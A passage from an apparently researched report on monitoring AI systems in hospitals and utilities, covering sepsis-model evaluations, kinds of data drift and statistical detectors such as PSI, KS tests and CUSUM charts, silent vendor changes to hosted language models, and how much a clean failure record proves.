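Other hospitals saw a smaller gap. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version silently on 198,494 visits and got 0.89 per visit and 0.84 per prediction. Local training and a different method probably both contributed. The choice of definition mattered about as much, since the score per visit ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also note that a model score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, so staff would be misled if they read it as a probability.

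Few studies measured whether patients did better. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. This appears to be the MetroHealth study covered in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, which would mean it tested the much-criticised first version of the Epic model. If so, a model with a poor score helped patients because someone had arranged for a pharmacist to act on its flags.

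*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* makes a larger claim. It reports that after staff at one health system began to see the model's scores, the death rate among all inpatients was 1.21%, one-third below the expected 1.82%. About one-third of US patients who die in hospital have sepsis, so the model would have had to prevent nearly every sepsis death to achieve this alone. The study had only four months of live data and no comparison hospital, so other changes probably explain part of the difference.

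### What practitioners say is missing

Operators outside health care have much less published evidence, and no settled method for producing it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) collects the problems that practitioners face. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. Staff also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the workshop comments and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

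| Category | What it asks | What a water utility might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Burst alarms against the bursts that crews find |
| Operational | Does it run consistently across its infrastructure? | Hours when the software was down or slow |
| Human factors | Is it clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Whether staff understand the alarms and act on them |
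| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to feed it false sensor readings |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Whether its logs meet the regulator's rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some districts wait longer for repairs |

Practitioners told NIST that they lacked trusted monitoring standards, good ground truth, and agreed baselines and thresholds for corrective action. Some did not know what to do after finding an anomaly. They also had trouble detecting drift, combining logs from scattered systems, and hiring people who could interpret them. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the literature, which may mean researchers have neglected a problem practitioners face every day.

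The report documents these problems but does not set a standard. It concentrates on generative AI and covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. An operator could therefore monitor all six categories and still not notice that its reserve had shrunk.

### Five things to track

To detect hidden fragility, an operator needs to track the service outcome, performance in extreme conditions, staff overrides, time to detection and remaining margin. The operator should start before the AI goes live, because it can't record a baseline afterwards. Workshop participants raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. All five measures could become unreliable in this way.

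The outcome should be something the public would recognise, such as customer-hours without water. Managers whose bonuses depend on it may reclassify interruptions as planned work. Records can also change without any change in the service. In *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, the share of hospital stays with a sepsis code rose from 2.62% to 4.48% after an AI system was introduced, while a separate estimate of actual cases stayed at about 9.2%. Staff had become better at recording sepsis, but someone looking only at the codes would have concluded that cases had risen.

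Operators should report performance in extreme conditions separately, for example the forecast error on the ten coldest days of each year. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts from the first Epic model jumped when COVID-19 reached the hospitals, even though there were fewer patients. An average from ordinary months would have been a poor guide to the workload. An operator under pressure to improve its extreme-day figures may tune the model to the last cold snap or argue about which days count, so it should define extreme days in advance.

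An override occurs when staff reject the model's output. As the pump-schedule example showed, a low number of overrides is ambiguous, so the operator also needs to check a random sample of accepted outputs to see how many of them staff should have rejected. Setting a target for the number of overrides encourages staff to approve everything if the target is low, or to reject good advice if it is high.

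Time to detection is the time between when a fault or wrong output begins and when someone notices it. Operators usually have to get the start time from logs or an independent sensor. The average leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, so a team can look fast by finding only the easy ones. A team can also detect faults faster by lowering the alarm threshold, but this causes more false alarms.

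Remaining margin is the measure most likely to reveal hidden fragility before harm occurs. Suppose the town with the eight-hour water tank lets AI schedule its pumps. Before the change, the tank never held less than five hours' supply. Now it sometimes drops to two, because the software delays pumping until electricity is cheap. No customer has noticed, but at those moments the town can survive a pump failure of only two hours. A target for margin can lead an operator to count reserves that may not work, such as a standby generator that nobody has started for a year. The operator has to run the generator under load before counting it.

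## Drift: how a model in service gets worse unnoticed

A model applies rules it learned from past data. If conditions change and nobody retrains it, those rules can start to give wrong answers. Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and the right answer, that can make its outputs worse. The software keeps running and the outputs look normal, so drift often leads to silent failure, which is wrong output that triggers no error message or alarm. Practitioners told NIST that they had trouble detecting drift. One reason is that drift takes several forms, and a method that catches one can miss another.

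### Three kinds of drift

In the table, X stands for a model's inputs, Y for the right answer and P for probability. The example model detects burst pipes from pressure readings.

| What changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | P(X) changes, P(Y given X) does not | Low pressure becomes more common, but a given reading is as likely as before to mean a burst |
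| How often each outcome occurs (label shift) | P(Y) changes, P(X given Y) does not | Pipes burst twice as often, but each burst still causes the same drop in pressure |
| The relation between input and answer (concept drift) | P(Y given X) changes | After the company fits new valves, a drop that used to mean a burst often means that a valve has closed |

The first two definitions follow *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), which notes that real changes are often mixed. In an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common, and mutations or partly effective vaccines can also change its symptoms.

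Podkopaev and Ramdas also separate harmful shifts from benign ones, which leave performance about the same. If a demand forecast is equally accurate on hot and cold days, a hotter summer won't make it less accurate overall. But a change in outcome frequencies alone can be harmful. If faults become much rarer, the precision of the fault detector in the previous section falls sharply, even though the detector still distinguishes faulty hours from healthy ones as well as before.

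### Drift that operators and suppliers cause

Some drift starts inside the operator's own systems. Suppose a technician replaces a flow meter that reports cubic metres per hour with one that reports litres per second. The same flow that used to appear as 36 now appears as 10, and the model treats the change as a collapse in flow.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives a subtler example, involving the models banks use to predict who will default on a loan. One such model might rate customers as high risk if lenders have checked their credit more than twice in two months. If a new lender then enters the market and checks everyone's credit for marketing purposes, every customer looks riskier, though nobody has become less able to pay. Software that compares inputs over time would detect the change, but it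 couldn't show whether the customers had changed or only the measurement.

Drift can also come from a vendor that updates a model without telling its customers, which is a particular problem with language models.

A third cause is the model's own influence on events. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes how a lender may charge more interest to people its model rates as likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. The usual response is to retrain the model on newer data. But according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), each newly deployed model can shift the data again, so it is no longer the best model for the conditions it created.

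Retraining can make a model's forecasts alternate between two errors. Suppose demand on a hot day is 1,000 MW, or 900 MW if the grid operator appeals to the public to save power. The operator makes an appeal whenever its model forecasts more than 950 MW.

1. The model forecasts 1,000 MW, so the operator makes an appeal. Demand is 900 MW and the forecast looks 100 MW too high.
2. Engineers retrain the model on that result. On the next hot day it forecasts 900 MW, so the operator makes no appeal, and demand is 100 MW above the forecast.
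3. Engineers retrain it again, and the cycle repeats.

A forecast above 950 MW leads to demand of 900 MW, and a lower forecast leads to demand of 1,000 MW, so no single forecast can be right. The operator can break this cycle by recording when it appealed for lower demand and by forecasting demand both with and without an appeal.

### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

Electricity demand in the spring of 2020 is a well-measured case of drift in an essential service. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested several models on French demand. The standard model was the type that EDF, the main French electricity provider, relies on most. It predicts demand from the calendar, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. Its average error more than tripled in the first month of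 lockdown.

| Model | Error, 1 September to 15 March | Error, 16 March to 15 April | Error, 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Continuously updated, with a break at the lockdown | not applicable | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Adjusted using Italian data | not applicable | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Treats every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix of all models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

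The continuously updated model kept the shape of each effect it had learned, such as the curve linking temperature to demand, and adjusted the weight of each one as new figures came in. The adjustment based on Italian data helped only at the start. Italy had locked down a week before France, so its data gave some evidence of what would happen to French demand. Over the first two days, the adjusted model's typical error was 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the standard model. Its forecasts then got worse because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

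The "Saturday" model was poor by itself but lowered the mix's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%. It forecast too little demand while the others forecast too much, so some of the errors cancelled out. Obst and colleagues used actual temperatures instead of forecast ones, so errors in live use would probably have been somewhat larger.

Other places fared worse. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) found that a model trained on earlier data had errors of over 10% in many cases, compared with a typical 2–4% before the pandemic. Adding data on people's movements brought the errors back to about the usual level. An operator may not need to wait long to make such a correction. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) corrected existing forecasts with similar data and needed very few lockdown observations.

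French grid staff knew about the lockdown, and experts immediately began correcting the forecasts by hand. The models at first overestimated demand, so the immediate danger was a surplus of power. If an unannounced change had pushed demand up by as much, the operator would have had to draw roughly 3,000 MW from its reserves before anyone understood the cause. Continuous updating would have helped with that too, but a model that quickly adapts to new demand will also adapt to false readings from a broken meter.

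### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A bank may have to wait 12 months to learn whether its borrowers default. Banks therefore monitor the inputs in the meantime, often with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the values of one input into groups and compares each group's share of the new data, p, with its share of the training data, q:

PSI = sum over all groups of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

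Suppose a company trained a model on pumps of which 50% had low running hours, 30% medium and 20% high. The shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The three terms of the PSI are 0.10, 0 and 0.14, which add up to 0.24. That is above the alarm limit of 0.2 in one common rule of thumb, but below the limit of 0.25 in another.

A fixed limit also ignores the amount of data. Even if nothing has changed, a small sample will differ from the training data by chance. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) gives an approximation from which an operator can work out the size of this effect. With g groups, n new readings and m old ones, the PSI averages about

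(g − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

when there is no drift. With ten groups, 50 new readings and a very large training set, that is 0.18, already close to the limit.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured the resulting false alarms by simulating 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 inputs and no drift. With a limit of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 readings a day. It did so on 29 days with 100 readings, about 12 with 150, fewer than two with 200, and none with 300 or more. A small utility with a few dozen readings a day could therefore get an alarm every day from a stable model.

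Two-sample tests are an older alternative that takes sample size into account. They estimate how likely a difference this large would be if both sets of data came from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the shares of old and new readings at or below each value and takes the largest gap. In the pump example, 50% of the old pumps and 30% of the new ones had low running hours, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare many inputs together. It adds the average similarity among the old readings to that among the new ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new.

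The KS test did best overall in Singh's comparison. It raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 and detected the largest drift on up to 90% of days. MMD raised few false alarms but detected almost nothing at its default settings. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold, which corrects for testing many inputs, substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without the correction.

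*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) altered images in many ways to compare methods of detecting shifts in data. The best method applied Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to an image classifier's outputs rather than to the images. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. A slow drift could therefore continue for a long time before a test like this detected it.

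Large samples have the opposite problem, because tests on them detect differences too small to matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the official training and test images of a standard set of handwritten digits, because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right. This difference did not harm the classifier. A utility with millions of meter readings would get many alarms of this kind.

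Newer methods still have to trade missed drift against false alarms. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026) compared several methods on models that customers rent from a provider. On one dataset, SCSD missed 2% of drift events but raised 1,650 false alarms, while MPDD raised no false alarms but missed 29% of drift events. Like Singh's study and the image tests, this was an experiment on existing datasets. There is much less evidence on how well such detectors work inside an operating utility or hospital.

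### The cumulative sum chart

A plain control chart raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal. It is good at catching sudden jumps, but a small, lasting shift can stay within the limits for weeks. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from successive readings:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h

Here z(t) is the latest reading, measured in standard deviations above its normal average. The reading can be an input or, if the correct answer is known soon enough, the model's error. The constant k is usually half the size of the shift the operator wants to catch. Subtracting k pulls the sum down while conditions are normal, and the reset to zero keeps past good readings from hiding a new problem.

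*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with k = 0.5 and h = 5 in which the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth reading.

| Reading | z(t) | Calculation | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 + 0.50 − 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.59 + 1.89 − 0.5 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 2.98 + 1.86 − 0.5 | 4.35 |
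| 11 | 1.14 | 4.35 + 1.14 − 0.5 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 4.98 + 1.43 − 0.5 | 5.91: alarm |

The alarm comes on the fifth reading after the change. The plain chart gives no alarm, because no single reading reaches three standard deviations from normal.

If the average rises by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per reading and should reach 5 after about ten. Tables from SAS, a statistical software company, give an average of 10.4 readings, while the plain chart takes about 44. With no shift, the sum chart raises a false alarm about once every 931 readings. Operators usually want to catch falls too, so they run a second sum chart in the other direction, and the pair gives a false alarm about once every 465 readings.

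Changing h trades false alarms against delay. These figures are for a pair of charts with k = 0.5:

| h | Readings between false alarms | Delay, shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 17 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 168 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 465 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 51 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Each step up in h makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays the detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only two readings. That delay is worth accepting if readings are hourly, but not if they are monthly, because it then lasts two months. With hourly readings and h = 5, one pair of charts gives a false alarm about every 19 days, but 50 pairs would give one about every nine hours. The plain chart detects shifts of three standard deviations or more slightly faster, so many operators run both kinds.

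The tables assume independent readings, but infrastructure readings are often correlated. If a demand forecast is too high at noon, it will probably be too high at one o'clock. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the example of a chart designed to raise one false alarm every 200 readings. When successive readings have a correlation of 0.5, it raises one every 38. The standard remedy is to model the pattern in the readings and chart only the differences between the readings and the model's predictions.

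### Tests that allow continuous checking

Ordinary statistical tests assume that someone looks at the data once. If an operator runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every day on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%. Adding each day's data to the same growing sample doesn't solve this. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard test with a 10% false alarm rate for a single check, and the rate quickly rose above that when they checked after every observation.

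They propose a test that an operator can check as often as it likes. It works on the model's error rate, so it ignores changes in the inputs that do no harm:

1. Measure the model's error rate on a test set before deployment, and calculate an upper bound for the true rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, the increase in errors that the operator is willing to accept.
3. As right answers arrive in service, keep updating a lower bound for the current error rate. The formula for this bound holds at all times together, not just at one.
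4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 1 plus the tolerance.

For example, if a model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 test cases, the margin of uncertainty is 2.5 percentage points and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm sounds once the operator can be confident that the live error rate is above 17.5%. The operator chooses the maximum chance of ever having a false alarm, say 5%, and this limit holds however long the monitoring runs.

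In one experiment, researchers distorted images of handwritten digits in several clearly visible ways. Only one distortion, moving the digit within the image, consistently did enough harm to set off the alarm. A monitor that only compared inputs could have raised an alarm for every distortion.

The guarantee can make the test slow. When conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record can mask a recent rise in errors. If a model has made 10,000 predictions with a 10% error rate and the rate then doubles, it takes another 10,000 predictions for the average to reach 15%. Starting a new test at regular intervals avoids this, but the operator then has to accept occasional false alarms, as with the CUSUM chart. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method that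 also limits the chance of a false alarm and is designed to detect harmful shifts sooner.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needs ground truth, though this can arrive late or cover only some cases. A model that predicts failures 30 days ahead could be wrong for a month before the test had any outcome data.

### Why watching the inputs is not enough

Operators may monitor only a model's inputs because these are available immediately and ground truth is not. This detects a faulty meter or an unusual season, but it can completely miss a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome the model is meant to predict.

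Suppose a company has 1,000 pumps, and its model flags the 100 that vibrate most. Inspections find worn bearings in 40 of the flagged pumps and nine of the other 900. The supplier then switches to a bearing that vibrates less as it wears. As the company replaces old bearings, the overall pattern of vibration readings stays the same, and the model still flags 100 pumps, 40 of which have worn bearings. But the number of unflagged pumps with worn bearings rises from nine to 45.

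| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PSI of the vibration readings | 0 | 0 |
| Pumps flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |
| Worn bearings the model misses | 9 of 49 | 45 of 85 |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 47% |

The input monitor doesn't reveal the drift, and the crews' reports don't either if the crews inspect only the flagged pumps. To detect it, the company would have to inspect some unflagged pumps at random or wait for them to fail.

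A more sophisticated calculation on the same data would not help, because the readings and the model's outputs look the same before and after the change. Any formula that uses only those will give the same accuracy estimate both times, but the true accuracy has changed, so at least one estimate must be wrong. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, in general, nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new data without either ground truth or assumptions about how the data have changed. Collecting more inputs would not help either, according to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), because they give a more precise picture of the inputs but can't show which of the possible relations between input and answer holds.

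Operators can estimate how a change in weather will affect a model's accuracy if they assume that its accuracy on each kind of day stays the same. Suppose a model is right on 95% of mild days and 80% of hot days. If the share of hot days rises from 50% to 80%, its overall accuracy will fall from 87.5% to 83% under this assumption. But if people buy air conditioners and demand on hot days becomes harder to predict, the estimate will be too high, and operators won't be able to tell from the temperature data.

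*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a method that estimates a model's errors from its inputs and raises an alarm when large estimated errors become more common. The method can separate harmful changes from harmless ones as long as the estimates stay accurate. They would not stay accurate in the pump example, because an estimate based on the vibration readings would be the same before and after the new bearings were fitted.

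The lockdown falls between these cases. On the first morning, the date, the temperature and the previous day's demand all looked normal. But within days, the recent demand figures that the French model used as inputs had fallen sharply, so an input monitor would have caught the change, though later than anyone who followed the news. Operators can often learn about a change in the relation between input and answer from the people who caused it. The pump company's purchasing department knew about the new bearings, and a rule requiring it to tell whoever maintains the model would have taken very little effort.

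Input monitoring can still help an operator decide where to look for ground truth. Rabanser and colleagues checked a classifier's answers against the correct labels for only the images that looked least like the training data. They needed labels for only one in a hundred to one in a thousand images to get a good idea of whether a shift was harmful. Their datasets came with correct labels, but an operator would have to obtain them, for instance by inspecting equipment. The operator should also check a random sample, because the worn pumps in the example did not look unusual.

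### Language models that vendors change

Many operators use language models that run on a provider's computers, and the provider can change these models at any time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several such changes, including training a model further, compressing it to save money and rewriting its standing instructions. The operator's own software and data stay the same, so its change records don't explain why the answers are different.

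The best field study of this is *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). The team monitored 189 endpoints, the internet addresses at which providers serve particular models, for over four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first pieces of its reply. These probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the team compared each set of 24 readings with the previous set and counted only very large differences.

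The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an operator relying on ten endpoints would face eight or nine changes a year. The rate varied widely by provider, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two would not share details and two did not reply.

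Without confirmation from the providers, some of the 37 could be false alarms, and the strict threshold probably missed smaller changes. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether the answers got worse. But hourly checks of one endpoint cost only about $0.14 a year at the prices of one OpenAI model, compared with $146 and $332 for the two alternatives tested. In tests on smaller models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Its main practical limit is that only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, return the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that uses only the model's answers, so it could cover the rest.

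Some changes are unusual and not intended by the provider. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, got a version running on altered instructions. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

An operator can use an alarm of this kind to decide when to test the model again. *You've Changed* (2025) adds that it helps developers explain a sudden change in their own application, because they can check the language model first. To find out whether an update did any harm, an operator needs a fixed set of requests from its own work, with answers that staff have checked. With 200 requests, a fall from 90% to 86% correct could easily be chance, so the set has to be larger if small losses matter. It should also include requests from past emergencies, because an update can make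 the model worse at situations staff rarely ask about without affecting its routine answers.

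## Rare events: what a clean record proves

Operators can estimate a model's error rate by counting its errors, but they may have none of the worst failures to count. If an AI has run for years without causing an outage, its operator has to decide how low a failure rate that record supports.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

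(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean trials, the bound is about 3%, which means that if the true rate were higher, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3%.

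If each hour of running counts as a trial, the rule gives these requirements:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | Time for one system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per hour | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a million per hour | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

An operator with 1,000 identical controllers would still need 342 years to support the last claim. The same calculation applies to road vehicles. The safety standard ISO 21448 sets the distance a test vehicle must cover without a hazardous incident. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the formula for that distance, which at 95% confidence is three divided by the target incident rate. The paper adds that the test drives must also cover the relevant hazardous situations.

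That condition matters even more for a power or water company. In 3.4 years without a failure, a grid forecasting model might have been used in three severe cold snaps. For cold snaps, n is then 3, not 30,000, and the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 63%. The model could fail in more than half of all cold snaps and still have a reasonable chance of a clean record. With one cold snap a year, it would take 29 years without a failure to get the bound below 10%.

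### Littlewood and Strigini on the limits of testing

In their classic paper *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how long a program will keep working if all we know is that it has run for a time t without failing. Starting from no prior belief about the failure rate, they found that the chance of surviving a further time s is t ÷ (t + s). A system that has run for 3.4 years without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 3.4 years, and about a one-in-four chance of lasting another ten.

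A common target for critical systems in civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An assessor with no other evidence would need to see a billion hours without such a failure before giving even odds that the next billion would also be free of one.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testers needed 6,380 units of running time to reach an average of 289 units between failures, and 74,364 to reach 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold, because people first remove the faults that show up often.

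In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what can be proved. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner has the resources to collect. They also noted that requirements had become stricter without matching progress in checking whether systems meet them. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

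### Combining the record with earlier evidence

An operator usually knows something about a system before switching it on. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with the operating record, but it normally requires a full probability distribution for the failure rate. Few people could justify one, and when the record contains no failures, the result depends heavily on the distribution chosen. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal", and the method finds the least favourable distribution that fits it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to self-driving cars.

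Call the prior confidence θ, the design goal ε and the failure rate to rule out p. After n clean hours,

confidence that the rate is below p = θG ÷ (θG + (1 − θ)B)

where G = (1 − ε)^n and B = (1 − p)^n. G is the chance of the clean record if the system only just meets its goal, and B is the chance if it only just misses the claim, which makes it as hard as possible to expose.

Suppose a water company wants 95% confidence that its pump controller fails less often than once in 10,000 hours, and the design goal was once in 100,000 hours.

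| Prior confidence in the design goal | Clean hours needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 | 11 months |
| 50% | 32,700 | 3.7 years |
| 10% | 57,100 | 6.5 years |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. To show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the standard method requires 275 million miles without a death. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor starts out only 10% confident.

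So the result depends almost entirely on whether the 90% prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system that contains no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A supplier's good reputation is a weaker basis. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a prior of only 90% for a supplier whose last eight products all met such a goal, and someone would first have to show that all eight had met it.

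### "It has worked for years, so it is safe"

All these calculations assume that conditions and the model have stayed the same, and that somebody would have noticed a failure. Each assumption is harder to rely on when the system uses AI.

Conditions change through drift and through the operator's own choices. A clean record built up with a 300 MW reserve is poor evidence about the service once the operator has cut that reserve to 210 MW. The old record can still provide some evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 clean summer ones. That estimate depends on one set of assumptions and applies to a move to easier conditions.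 An operator whose grid model has a record from mild winters couldn't claim that harsher winters are no more dangerous.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, so an update resets the record. For Zhao and colleagues, how much the old record counts depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the old version did. The last figure is so high because the method has to allow a 20% chance that the old version was excellent and the new one is not, which no number of miles in the old version can rule out.

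An operator that wants to keep its record therefore needs good evidence about each update, which is hard to get when a supplier makes the changes. At the rate of suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues measured, a hosted language model would change about three times in the 3.4 years needed for 30,000 clean hours. A forecasting model that retrains itself every night never keeps the same version for more than a day.

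A clean record proves less when some failures go unnoticed. If staff notice only a share d of failures, the upper bound on the total failure rate after n clean hours rises from 3 ÷ n to 3 ÷ (n × d). For example, if staff notice one in ten of a controller's failures, 30,000 clean hours rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000 per hour, which is ten times the bound that would apply if they noticed every failure.

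Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records that count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### Creating the bad day in advance

If waiting for rare events takes too long, an operator can try to produce them. The simplest way is a stress test, which raises demand or removes equipment until something fails. Engineers trust such tests on a bridge because strength varies smoothly with load, so a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally lacks this continuity and fails on particular combinations of events. They saw stress testing of software mainly as a debugging aid. A demand model might work at −15°C and fail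 at −8°C on a public holiday with one meter out of service. A harsh test is therefore better evidence about the pumps, batteries and reserves than about the model.

Simulation can concentrate on rare conditions. Suppose cold snaps occur on one day in 1,000 and an operator simulates 300 of them without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the chance of failure per cold snap, or one failure from this cause per 100,000 days. Waiting for 300 real cold snaps would take more than 800 years. The daily bound covers only failures caused by cold snaps, and it becomes five times higher if the climate makes them five times as common. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that scenario-based testing still lacks agreed rules for when to stop and how to estimate the remaining risk. It also finds that neither scenario-based testing nor ordinary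 mileage is always better.

Operators can test a model on past disasters instead of invented ones. The operator feeds the model the data that were available before, say, a historic flood, and compares its output with what happened. The flood must not be in the model's training data, and there are usually few to choose from. Five replays without a failure give an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. If the model is a controller and would have opened a floodgate an hour earlier than staff did, the recorded water levels after that moment no longer apply, and engineers have to simulate them. The result then depends on the simulation, as Salako and Muhammad note of similar reconstructions for cars.

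A newer approach searches for dangerous conditions. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and had an algorithm make small changes to the initial weather until the forecast storm turned west as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm was stronger than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found similar cases for four other hurricanes. A grid operator could test its emergency plans against such a storm. However, the method does not give the storm's probability, and the storm is only as realistic as the weather model that produced it.

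### Can AI forecast a storm stronger than any it has seen?

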